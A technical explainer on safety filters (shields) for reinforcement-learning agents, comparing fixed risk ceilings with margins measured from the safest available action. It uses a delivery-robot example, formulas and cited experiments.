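# Relative and absolute risk thresholds for filtering an agent's actions

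## What an action filter is and how it measures risk

An action filter is a component that determines which of an agent's actions take effect. The agent may be a robot, an autopilot or a program built on a language model. The filter estimates how likely each action is to lead to harm, then allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. To choose among these options, it needs a rule that sets how much risk is too much.

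Suppose a gust catches a delivery drone between two buildings. The safest direction carries a 5% chance of hitting a wall, the next safest 6%, and the rest far more. A filter with an absolute threshold holds every action to the same fixed limit, say 1%, so it blocks every direction, even the safest. A filter with a relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available, so it allows the 5% direction and perhaps the 6% one, though neither would be acceptable in calm weather. Cano Córdoba (2025) compares the two thresholds in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems. The choice between them affects how often a filter stops useful work and what it can guarantee about harm.

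Several fields developed such filters under different names. In safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error while limiting the damage they do, the filter is a shield, a program that uses a model of the environment to predict the consequences of actions. In runtime assurance, the supervision of aircraft and robots while they operate, it is a monitor that overrides the main controller when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that pulled an F-16 out of a dive in May 2016 after the student pilot had passed out. In language model moderation, the filter is usually a classifier, a second model that scores a draft reply or a planned tool call before the reply reaches the user or the call runs.

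### Agents, states and policies

Most of the theory of filters uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. An agent acts in a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, which for a drone might be its position and speed, and the agent picks one of the available actions. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number it is trained to maximize over time. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. It maps the current state, or sometimes the whole history, to an action or to probabilities for several actions.

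The standard model of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which amounts to a table with one row for every pair of state and action. Each row lists the possible next states and their probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that delivers a package across a city laid out as a grid, with wind from the southwest. In the row for flying north from cell 4A, the drone reaches cell 4B with probability p, and the wind pushes it into a building in cell 5B with probability 1 − p.

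Such tables grow very large. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built a filter for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a full model of one maze has roughly 10⁵⁰ states. They left out details that didn't affect safety, such as which dots the player had already eaten, which reduced the number to about 10¹². They estimated the probabilities by watching how the ghosts moved in small mazes. Such estimates can be wrong, so two recent papers, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replace each probability with a range and calculate with the worst values in it.

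### The idea of a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on systems that react to a stream of inputs. An agent in training learns by trial and error, so penalties for accidents only teach it after it has had some, and even a fully trained agent may choose an unsafe action. Before training starts, a shield's designers write the safety requirement in formal logic, add a rough description of how the environment can behave, and compute from the two which actions are safe in which states. They want the shield to block an action only if it could endanger safety.

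Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, at most one litre a second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The finished shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve then could fill the tank to capacity, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres while none flowed out.

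The calculation treats the environment as an opponent. As Könighofer and colleagues explain it, the algorithm starts with the set of bad states. It then adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to add. From any state outside the final set, the agent can avoid the bad states forever, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent outside the set. If the model is correct, a shielded agent never violates the safety requirement, during training or afterwards. In one of their demonstrations, a second drone tries to cause a collision. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned its delivery route in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took.

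A shield that allows no risk gives a very unlikely accident the same weight as a likely one. A real drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will swerve into it, so such a shield may leave it very few actions. Jansen and colleagues therefore had their shield compute the probability of harm after each action and compare it with a threshold. The dispute between fixed and relative thresholds begins with this change, because a shield that requires complete safety has no threshold to set.

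### Look-ahead risk

The look-ahead risk of an action is the probability of reaching a bad state after taking it, if every later choice is the safest one possible. Write x for the present state, a for the action, y for a possible next state and h for the number of steps counted. Then

risk(x, a, h) = the sum, over all y, of P(y | x, a) × lowest(y, h − 1)

Here P(y | x, a) is the entry in the table. lowest(y, k) equals 1 if y is a bad state and 0 if y is not bad and no steps remain. Otherwise it is the smallest value of risk(y, b, k) among the actions b open to the agent in y, and the action with that value is the safest one available. A computer fills in the values for no remaining steps, then for one, and so on up to h. The work grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

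For the drone in cell 4A, let p be 0.95. Over a single step, flying north has a risk of 0.05, the chance that the wind carries the drone into the building. Over more steps, the risk is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the lowest risk available from cell 4B. The risk a filter assigns to an action therefore depends on choices its designers made, such as how many steps to count.

The designers of an action filter first decide what counts as harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. A filter that counts any breach of that distance as harm will report more risk than one that counts only collisions. The definition can also depend on fault. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers of self-driving cars often settle for "legal safety", which leaves out unavoidable accidents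 that other road users cause. Harm that the model does not represent has no effect on the measured risk. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot make the vision system recognise an obstacle.

The horizon, h, matters as much, because a filter that checks only the present moment misses harm that is about to happen. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes applying such filters from control engineering to conversations with AI systems. In its hypothetical example, a filter changes a reply so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. Here too, the original reply would do no damage until the user acted on it.

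Looking further ahead also causes problems. If a drone faces an unavoidable 0.1% chance of an accident at every step, its risk is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand. Over an unlimited run, every action has a risk close to 1, so the measure can't be used to tell good actions from bad ones. Errors in the model also build up with each step. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on something real, such as the length of the mission or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues used ten steps for Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because ten steps of foresight were not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

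The assumption about later choices is easier to overlook. Könighofer and colleagues describe a small model with four successive decisions. At each one, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. At the first decision, if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, A has a risk of 0 and B a risk of 0.1. If it makes the riskiest choices afterwards, A has a risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and B has 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The second pair mostly measures how badly the agent might behave later, and the gap between A and B is smaller.

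Jansen and colleagues saw the appeal of the pessimistic version, since a limit on it would hold whatever the agent did next, but they warned that it could leave some states with no permitted action. Shields generally use the safest-choice assumption, including the two from 2026 that work with ranges of probabilities. This is reasonable if the filter can still steer the agent to the safest action later. But the resulting number is a lower bound, so an agent that keeps taking risks will come to harm more often than its look-ahead risk at the first step suggests.

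### Offering a list or checking a choice

A filter can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call these two arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding, though later papers mostly use the terms pre-shield and post-shield. In preemptive shielding, the filter gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the filter checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

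In principle, a filter that lists the allowed actions and a filter that checks the agent's chosen action are interchangeable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows how to turn either into the other. The list contains every action the checking filter would leave unchanged, and the check looks up the agent's choice in the list and falls back on the safest actions if it is missing. In practice, the two differ more. A list requires a learning algorithm that accepts one as input and enough time to examine every action. A checking filter can be added to an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the filter.

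A filter can replace an unsafe action with a random safe action, a fixed emergency manoeuvre or the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the agent can rank several actions, and the filter takes the first safe one. Krasowski and colleagues compared lists of safe actions, plain replacement and the closest-safe-action method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe, and plain replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. However, an agent trained behind a checking filter may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the filter has always caught them, so the filter has to stay on after training.

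### Errors, availability and calibration

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false block stops an acceptable action, and a false pass allows an unacceptable one. Some filters are designed to prevent false passes even if that causes many false blocks. The methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey allow an action only after verifying that it is safe, using a model designed to overestimate what could go wrong. They may reject safe actions, but they never accept an unsafe one if the model covers everything relevant. When a filter tolerates some risk, a bad outcome alone does not prove a false pass. An action with a true risk of one in a thousand will occasionally end in an accident, and allowing it may still have been right.

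Availability is how much of the agent's useful activity the filter lets through. Papers on shields usually call a similar property permissiveness or minimal interference. Safety and availability are each trivial to achieve alone, as Cano Córdoba shows with two deliberately useless shields. One lets every action through, and the other ignores the agent and always follows a different policy already known to be safe.

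The fallback is what the agent does when the filter blocks the proposed action or when no action passes. A drone might brake or land, and a language model might refuse to answer. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a fallback that permits only the safest available action, which amounts to a relative rule for emergencies.

An action filter depends on its risk estimates, which are usually tested for calibration. A filter is well calibrated if events it assigns probability p happen about a fraction p of the time, so that of a thousand actions rated at 0.02, about twenty lead to harm. Look-ahead risk estimates assume that the agent makes the safest choices after the action, so a fair test counts only runs in which it did. If the agent took further risks, a higher accident rate would not show that the estimate was wrong.

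### A delivery robot in three situations

A made-up example with three actions is enough to compare the rules. A delivery robot has to cross a yard it shares with vehicles, and at each step it can wait, go slowly or go fast. Harm means a collision within the next ten steps, and an action's risk is the probability of harm if the robot takes that action and then makes the safest choices. In the calm situation the yard is almost empty, in the ordinary one there is some traffic, and in the emergency a truck is reversing towards the robot and the driver has not seen the robot.

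| Situation | Wait | Go slowly | Go fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Emergency | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Waiting is the safest available action in every row, but its risk ranges from 0 to 0.4. Going fast through the calm yard is less dangerous than going slowly through the ordinary one. A filter that permitted only the safest action would always permit something, but its availability would be close to zero because the robot delivers nothing while it waits.

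## Fixed risk ceilings

A fixed ceiling, or absolute threshold, is the simplest rule an action filter can apply. The designer picks a number c between 0 and 1, and the filter passes an action if

risk(x, a, h) ≤ c

and blocks it otherwise.

With a ceiling of c = 0.05, the delivery robot may wait (0), go slowly (0.001) or go fast (0.02) in the calm yard, where the numbers in parentheses are risks. In ordinary traffic it may wait (0.01) or go slowly (0.03), but going fast (0.2) is over the ceiling. In the emergency even waiting has a risk of 0.4, so no action passes and the robot needs a fallback. If the designer lowers the ceiling to 0.01, the robot can no longer go fast in the calm yard, and in ordinary traffic it can only wait.

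### Computing a ceiling with Tempest

Tempest, a program from Graz University of Technology, computes filters of this kind. It is built on Storm, a model checker (software that calculates the probabilities of events in a model such as an MDP). *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a version that works with the Python tools most reinforcement learning researchers use. The user supplies a model of the environment, a definition of the unsafe states and a ceiling. In the paper's short example, the ceiling is 0.05, and Tempest computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps of each action. If no action passes, the filter permits the least risky one.

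Computing the risks is the slow part. Tempest does it once, before training, and stores the results, so a designer can try another ceiling without recomputing them.

In *TEMPEST*, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) set the threshold on the probability of staying safe, so their example value of 0.9 over 14 steps corresponds to c = 0.1. In the 2026 version, the user sets the threshold on the risk.

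Pranger and Könighofer tested two ceilings, 0.01 and 0.001, on an agent that had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. On a slippery tile, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding in the direction of the slope. In practice, each ceiling kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. Averaged over five training runs, the filtered agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early. The unfiltered agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

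### What a single pass guarantees

If the risk estimates are correct and the filter passes an action, the agent has at least one way to continue that keeps the probability of harm within the next h steps at or below c. But the agent might not continue that way. At the next step, the filter recalculates the risk over a new horizon without counting the risk the agent has already taken, so the permitted risks can add up over a run.

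An action that passes the filter may also lead to a state with no action below the ceiling, because an action's risk is an average over the states it might lead to. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state seven times out of eight, and otherwise to an emergency in which the lowest risk is 0.4. Its risk is 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05, so it passes, but one time in eight the robot ends up in a state where the filter would block every action. In general, an action that passes has at most a c/t chance of leading to a state where the lowest remaining risk is t or more.

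*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports how often agents came to harm over whole runs when their actions were filtered with a ceiling of 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps. The filters learned the environment's probabilities during training. In four of five simulated environments, the trained agents came to harm in at most 4.5% of runs. In the fifth, where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random, they came to harm in 8.3%. The filter there mostly used its fallback because it found no action below the ceiling.

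The same experiments show how much a ceiling's effect depends on its horizon. In one environment, the agent chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, and the other gave more reward but could end in an accident at any step. With a 0.05 ceiling and horizons of 6 to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road and came to harm in 40.1% of runs, the same as with no filter. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no accidents, but its reward fell by nearly half.

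A designer gets a stronger guarantee by calculating each action's risk as if the agent will make the riskiest possible choices afterwards. If an action passes this test, the probability of harm over the next h steps stays at or below c even if the filter fails right after the action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) mention this variant in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* as a stricter alternative to the one they used.

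The stronger guarantee greatly reduces availability. Suppose the yard stays calm and each step at full speed carries an independent 2% chance of a collision. If the robot waits now and goes fast for the remaining nine steps, its risk is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 0.17. A ceiling of 0.05 would block even waiting, which is harmless in itself, because of what the robot might do later. This restriction may be justified for a filter that might have to hand over control without further supervision.

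### A ceiling of zero

The original shields of Alshiekh and colleagues correspond to c = 0 with an unlimited horizon. At this setting, checking one action at a time does guarantee safety for the whole run.

In the formula, risk is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so if an action has zero risk, every state it might lead to must have a lowest risk of zero. Each of those states therefore has at least one zero-risk action, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. An agent that starts in a state with a zero-risk action and takes only such actions never runs out of them and never reaches a bad state. The first step of this proof fails for a positive ceiling c, because an average risk below c can include states with risk well above c.

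The argument also requires an unlimited horizon and a correct model. If an action has zero risk over ten steps, the lowest risk achievable from the next state is guaranteed to be zero only over the remaining nine, so an accident at the eleventh step could be unavoidable.

A zero ceiling also has the advantage of never hindering an agent that is already safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for their shield, which blocks an action only when the model allows some sequence of environment responses that leads to a violation however the agent reacts. If every allowed response has some chance of occurring, taking the action would create a real risk of harm. The actual environment may never produce such a sequence, but the shield has no information that rules it out.

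Heck and colleagues show that once the designer permits some risk, no filter can always both enforce the limit and avoid hindering agents that are within it. Their proof uses a five-state model that can be pictured as two rooms, each with a harmless door and a deadly one. A fair coin decides which room the agent enters, and the designer allows a total probability of death of 0.5. An agent that would use the deadly door in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would use it in both is certain to die. When an agent in the first room reaches for the deadly door, the filter cannot tell what it would have done in the second. If the filter blocks the door, it hinders some agents that are within the limit. If it allows the deadly door in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit. The problem does not arise with a limit of zero, because an agent that would use either deadly door is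 then unsafe.

A zero ceiling also requires less information. To tell whether a risk is zero, a designer needs to know which events are possible, but not how likely they are. Alshiekh and colleagues could therefore use a rough model without probabilities.

A zero ceiling blocks any action that carries a risk, however small, which is the drawback that led Jansen and colleagues to introduce a threshold. If waiting in the calm yard had a risk of one in a billion, a zero ceiling would block it along with going slowly, which is a million times riskier. To keep the robot working, the designer would have to leave such accidents out of the model, which amounts to accepting a small risk without recording its size.

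A zero ceiling can be very restrictive even where complete safety is possible. Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield in several simulated tasks that an agent could complete without any risk of the bad outcome, and measured the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. For agents trained only to maximize reward, the share was 77% in a power management task, 21% in a drone delivery task, and 2% in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Agents trained to be cautious kept 98.7% of their choices in a larger version of the drone task, but only 2% in the corridor.

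### Two ceilings in a game of Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues compared a strict ceiling with a loose one in a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does the same, or by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. The game suits a study of risk because a snake that keeps well away from its opponent may lose the race for the apples.

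The filter was meant to prevent collisions with the other snake and with the agent's own body. A snake can change course only at a crossing, so the filter calculated the risks at the next crossing while the snake was in the corridor leading to it. It looked 15 steps ahead. In the researchers' timing tests, calculations up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second.

They trained agents in four ways: with no filter, with a ceiling of 0.01, with the same ceiling plus a penalty for every action the filter blocked, and with a ceiling of 0.5 plus the penalty. The penalties were meant to teach the agents which actions were dangerous. They repeated the experiment with two reward schemes. One rewarded eating apples and gave nothing for cutting off the opponent, which produced cautious snakes. The other gave less for apples and a large reward for any win, which encouraged reckless play.

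During training, every filtered agent did better than the unfiltered one. But among the cautious snakes, those with a ceiling of 0.01 earned slightly less than the one with a ceiling of 0.5. The strict ceiling kept them away from apples whenever there was a slight chance of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. The 0.5 ceiling was tested only with penalties, so it should be compared with the 0.01 agent that also received them.

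After training, the researchers had each of the reckless agents play 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with a 0.01 ceiling.

| Filter during training | Wins without a filter | Wins with a 0.01 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Ceiling of 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Ceiling of 0.01, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Ceiling of 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the filter on, no agent lost a game through a collision, and all four won about equally often. The differences in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. Without the filter, the agent trained unfiltered was clearly the best, and the one trained behind a 0.01 ceiling without penalties was the worst. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that an agent trained behind a filter should keep the filter after training.

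### Why agents come to depend on the filter

An agent that never crashes during training can't learn from crashing. Alshiekh and colleagues recognized this problem in 2017 and considered two ways to score an action that the filter replaces. If the designer gives the agent the reward that the replacement earned, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the dangerous action. Punishing the proposal helps but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid the action.

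The Snake results fit this account. At the same ceiling, penalties raised unfiltered wins from 698 to 776, still well short of 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they came too early. The filter penalised a turn that might lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent never saw the collision.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) confirms the effect and traces it to the way the agents learn. The researchers trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. Their filter was a control barrier function, a formula that measures each robot's distance from a collision without using probabilities. The filter adjusted the robots' movements as little as possible to keep that distance from shrinking too fast. Teams trained with a standard learning algorithm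 had a collision in 98.3% of test runs once the researchers removed the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. First, the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe movement. When a robot proposes to drive into its neighbour and the filter steers it away, the learning algorithm credits the dangerous proposal with the good result. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so they never practise getting out of one.

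The researchers tested a remedy for each. When the robots learned only from the movements they had actually carried out, the share of runs with a collision fell from 98.3% to 8.0%. The researchers then made up near-collision situations, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the robots to copy it. With both remedies, there were no collisions in 300 runs. The second remedy mattered most in crowds. When 16 of the robots were put together without further training, collisions occurred in every run with only the first remedy and in 7% of runs with both.

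Dependence on the filter can therefore be avoided, but this takes deliberate effort. An earlier method, *CBF-RL* (2025), used a filter during training and rewarded safer behaviour. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the method worked well for a single robot but led to collisions in up to 67% of runs with three robots.

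Another response is to accept the dependence and keep the filter permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety requirements in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter, and its agents learn strategies that rarely trigger it. The 2025 proof assumes a filter that prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. This corresponds to a ceiling of zero with a correct model, so the proof does not directly cover a ceiling of 0.01 or 0.05.

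### Choosing the ceiling

Papers on shields rarely give a basis for their choice of c. Tempest leaves the choice to the user, and the values in the experiments above, from 0.001 to 0.5, are mostly convenient round numbers. A designer with a real robot has at least three starting points for choosing c.

A fixed ceiling can be based on a tolerable rate of harm. Safety engineers often express acceptable risk as a number of accidents per year or per hour of operation, which the designer must convert into a probability per action. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot can accept one collision in 10,000 hours, and the robot makes a decision every second. That is 36 million decisions, so the average risk per decision must be about one in 36 million. If every action carried an immediate risk of 0.05, the robot would have a collision after about 20 seconds on average.

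The cautious way to convert a total acceptable risk into a ceiling for each action is to divide it by the number of actions expected. If the robot takes at most 1,000 actions in a day and the owner accepts a 1% chance of a collision per day, the ceiling is 0.00001. Gadipudi and colleagues use the same arithmetic in reverse when they multiply a limit on the collision probability at each step by the number of steps. The method works as long as some action always passes, but it is usually stricter than necessary because it allows for every action carrying the maximum permitted risk, and most actions in a quiet yard are far below the ceiling. A designer who knows how often the robot meets traffic could set a higher ceiling and still reach the same accident rate, though the guarantee would then depend on the traffic staying the same.

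A ceiling can also be set from the severity of the harm. If the owner accepts an expected loss of at most $1 per action, the ceiling is 0.01 for a collision that costs $100 in repairs and one in a million for an accident that costs $1 million. It therefore makes sense to use a separate ceiling for each kind of harm and allow an action only if each of its risks is below the corresponding ceiling. A single ceiling for "any collision" would either block actions that might brush the robot against a hedge or allow the same probability of hitting a pedestrian. Very low ceilings require risk estimates that are accurate at that scale, which are hard to obtain for rare accidents.

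None of these methods accounts for the purpose of the action. A 2% risk of a collision may be too high for delivering books but acceptable for delivering urgent medicine, and a fixed ceiling sets the same limit for both. Designers can test several ceilings in simulation, as Könighofer and colleagues did, to see how much useful work each one prevents, but they still have to decide how much risk that work is worth.

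## Margins measured from the safest available action

A relative margin allows an action if its risk is close enough to that of the safest one available. The limit on risk is low when the agent can be nearly certain of avoiding harm, and it rises when even the safest action is dangerous. In a paper first posted in 2018, Jansen and colleagues argued for such a rule because chance can leave an agent with only risky actions, some much safer than others.

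"Close enough" has at least three meanings. Write m for the lowest risk available in the present situation and risk(a) for the risk of action a. A risk-ratio margin passes an action if

risk(a) ≤ r × m

where r is 1 or more. With r = 2, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The shielding papers use δ = 1/r instead, so a δ of 1 passes only the safest actions and a smaller δ is more permissive.

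A safety-ratio margin compares the chances of avoiding harm. It passes an action if

1 − risk(a) ≥ s × (1 − m)

where s lies between 0 and 1. An additive margin passes an action if

risk(a) ≤ m + ε

where ε is zero or more.

Papers do not always make clear which margin they use. Jansen and colleagues' introduction describes blocking any action that raises the probability of harm by more than δ, which sounds additive, but their formal definition is a risk ratio. Cano Córdoba's thesis adapts that definition into a safety ratio. Its example uses a threshold of one half and a safest action that leads to harm 10% of the time. By the thesis's formula, another action passes if it avoids harm at least 45% of the time, but the text gives the figure as 20%. A risk ratio of 2 would allow a risk of up to 20%, so the example probably mixes the safety ratio with a risk ratio.

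### The robot under each margin

The delivery robot example shows how much the rules differ. Each cell below gives the highest risk allowed, followed by the actions that pass.

| Situation | Risk ratio, r = 2 | Safety ratio, s = 0.95 | Additive, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0: wait | 0.05: all three | 0.05: all three |
| Ordinary | 0.02: wait | 0.0595: wait, go slowly | 0.06: wait, go slowly |
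| Emergency | 0.8: all three | 0.43: wait | 0.45: wait |

Under the risk ratio, the robot has to wait in the calm yard, where going slowly carries a risk of one in a thousand, but can go at full speed in the emergency, when a truck is reversing towards it. Changing r does not fix this. As the designer raises r from 1, the first action allowed besides waiting is going slowly in the emergency, at r = 1.25, followed by going fast in the emergency, at r = 1.75. In ordinary traffic, the robot can go slowly only once r reaches 3, and fast only once r reaches 20. No value of r lets it move in the calm yard.

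With an additive margin, the actions pass in nearly the reverse order. Going slowly in the calm yard passes once ε reaches 0.001, and going fast in the emergency passes last, at 0.3. So no value of ε can reproduce the decisions of a risk ratio of 2.

The reason is clearer after subtracting m from each limit, which leaves the extra risk that the rule permits:

- risk ratio: (r − 1) × m
- safety ratio: (1 − s) × (1 − m)
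- additive: ε

A risk ratio permits extra risk in proportion to the danger already present, so it is strictest where danger is smallest. Suppose the robot faces each situation 1,000 times and always takes an action exactly at the limit. With r = 2, it will average no avoidable collisions in the calm yard, 10 in ordinary traffic and 400 in the emergency. With ε = 0.05, it will average 50 in each situation. With s = 0.95, it will average 50, 49.5 and 30, respectively.

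A risk ratio is much stricter than an additive margin when the safest action carries very little risk. If that risk is one in a million, an additive margin of 0.05 allows actions 50,000 times as dangerous, while a ratio of 2 allows a risk of at most two in a million. This strictness makes sense when the safest action also gets the work done, but in the calm yard the safest action is to wait, which delivers nothing. An owner who counts collisions would also care more about the 400 avoidable ones in the emergency than about a doubling of a tiny risk.

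The additive and safety-ratio margins look almost the same in the table but differ when every action is very dangerous. If the safest action has a risk of 0.96, an additive margin of 0.05 sets the limit at 1.01, so even an action certain to cause harm passes. A safety ratio of 0.95 sets the limit at 0.962. Any safety ratio above zero blocks an action that is certain to cause harm if another action has any chance of avoiding it. A risk ratio of 2 blocks nothing once the lowest risk reaches 0.5.

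An additive margin allows the same actions whether the designer works with risks or with probabilities of staying safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses one as a backup when no action meets its fixed ceiling. It then allows any action whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the highest available, which is the additive rule with κ in place of ε. Ratios, however, differ between the two scales. Doubling a risk from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the probability of staying safe by about 1%, from 0.99 to 0.98, while doubling a risk from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers it by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2.

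### Why some action always passes

A fixed ceiling can block every action, but a relative margin can't. Suppose the agent has a finite number of actions and at least one. Then some action has the lowest risk, m, and it passes all three tests:

- m ≤ r × m, because r is at least 1 and m is not negative
- 1 − m ≥ s × (1 − m), because s is at most 1
- m ≤ m + ε, because ε is not negative

Jansen and colleagues state as a lemma that their shield leaves an agent with no action only if the agent had none to begin with. Könighofer and colleagues cite the same property as their reason for generally setting their online shield's threshold relative to the lowest available risk.

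Jansen and colleagues also prove that their filter doesn't change the risk figures used to build it. Look-ahead risk is calculated assuming that the agent later makes the safest choices, which a relative margin never blocks. With no steps remaining, the filter has nothing to change. If the lowest risk of every state over k steps is unchanged, so is the risk of every action over k + 1 steps, because that risk is an average of the lowest risks of the next states. The safest action is still available, so the lowest risk over k + 1 steps stays the same too.

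When the margin is measured from the safest available action, a designer can work out the permitted actions for each state separately, and in parallel, without checking what the filter does elsewhere. A fixed ceiling doesn't allow this unless its fallback is the safest action. If the ceiling blocks every action in some later state and the robot then does something riskier than the safest action, such as stopping in the path of a truck, the risks calculated for earlier states are too low.

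The proof shows that the agent can always act, but not that it will be safe. In the emergency, the safest available action always passes the filter, yet it has a 40% chance of ending in a collision. A margin also doesn't limit the total harm over a whole run.

### When the lowest risk is zero

If the safest available action has zero risk (m = 0), then r × m = 0 for every ratio r. A risk-ratio margin then allows only actions with no risk, as a ceiling of zero would. In the calm yard, the filter would block the action of going slowly even if the designer set r to a million.

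The rule also responds oddly to small changes in the model. Suppose the designer decides that a vehicle might hit the waiting robot after all, with a probability of 0.0005. At r = 2, the limit rises from 0 to 0.001, and the robot may now go slowly because waiting has become more dangerous. All relative margins loosen as the lowest risk rises, but here whether the robot may go slowly depends entirely on a probability too small for most designers to measure.

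Risks of zero are common because look-ahead risk covers only a limited number of steps. If no vehicle can reach the robot within ten steps, every action has zero risk and the filter blocks nothing. If a vehicle is slightly closer, so that moving carries some risk but waiting carries none, the filter blocks every movement.

Heck and colleagues found this collapse in experiments. They tested 36 combinations of task, agent and limit on total risk, using four tasks, three agents per task and three limits. Every task had at least one policy that never reaches a bad state, though it may not complete the task, so the lowest possible risk at the start was zero. In all 36 combinations, the risk-ratio shield and a shield that permits no risk gave the same probability of harm and let through the same share of the agent's choices.

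They also give a small example in which the rule blocks a risk the designer has accepted. Suppose the designer accepts a 10% chance of harm over the whole run, and the agent makes a single choice between an action with no risk and one with a 10% risk. Both actions are within the limit, but a risk-ratio margin blocks the second. The rule can also pass an action that exceeds the limit. If the safest action has a 10% risk and the other has a 14% risk, a ratio of 2 passes both.

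The additive margin avoids the collapse, but in Heck and colleagues' tests it let every choice through in 12 of the 36 combinations and gave the same results as the zero-risk shield in 10. For a drone trained only to maximize reward, it let through 21% of choices at the two stricter limits, with a 0.1% chance of harm, and every choice at the loosest limit, with a 24% chance of harm. Heck and colleagues say the parameter of these shields is hard to tune.

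A designer who wants to keep the risk ratio could add a small allowance, so that an action passes if its risk is at most r × m + ε. With r = 2 and ε = 0.02, the robot may take any action in the calm yard and may wait or go slowly in ordinary traffic. The allowance does not fix the emergency case, where all three actions still pass.

### Comparing a margin with a ceiling

Cano Córdoba compares a safety-ratio margin with an absolute threshold when both are set to 0.6 and the safest available action has a 0.75 probability of staying safe. The absolute rule passes actions with a safety probability of at least 0.6, while the relative rule passes them down to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The relative rule therefore allows a risk of up to 0.55, compared with 0.4 under the absolute rule, so it passes some actions that are more likely than not to end in harm.

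The thesis presents this as an advantage of the absolute rule, which stays restrictive in critical states but may permit no action in some of them.

The thesis also notes that every action that passes the absolute rule passes the relative one. The best safety probability is at most 1, so multiplying it by 0.6 can't exceed 0.6. But this holds only because both rules use the same number, and a designer has no particular reason to do that. If s is 0.9 and the absolute threshold stays at 0.6, the relative rule requires a safety probability of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is stricter.

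A safety-ratio margin is stricter than a fixed ceiling c when the best available safety probability is above (1 − c)/s. With a ceiling of 0.2 and s = 0.95, the boundary is about 0.84. In ordinary traffic, the best safety probability is 0.99, so the ceiling allows the robot to go fast at a risk of 0.2, while the margin allows a risk of at most 0.0595. In the emergency, the best safety probability is 0.6, so the ceiling blocks every action, while the margin lets the robot wait.

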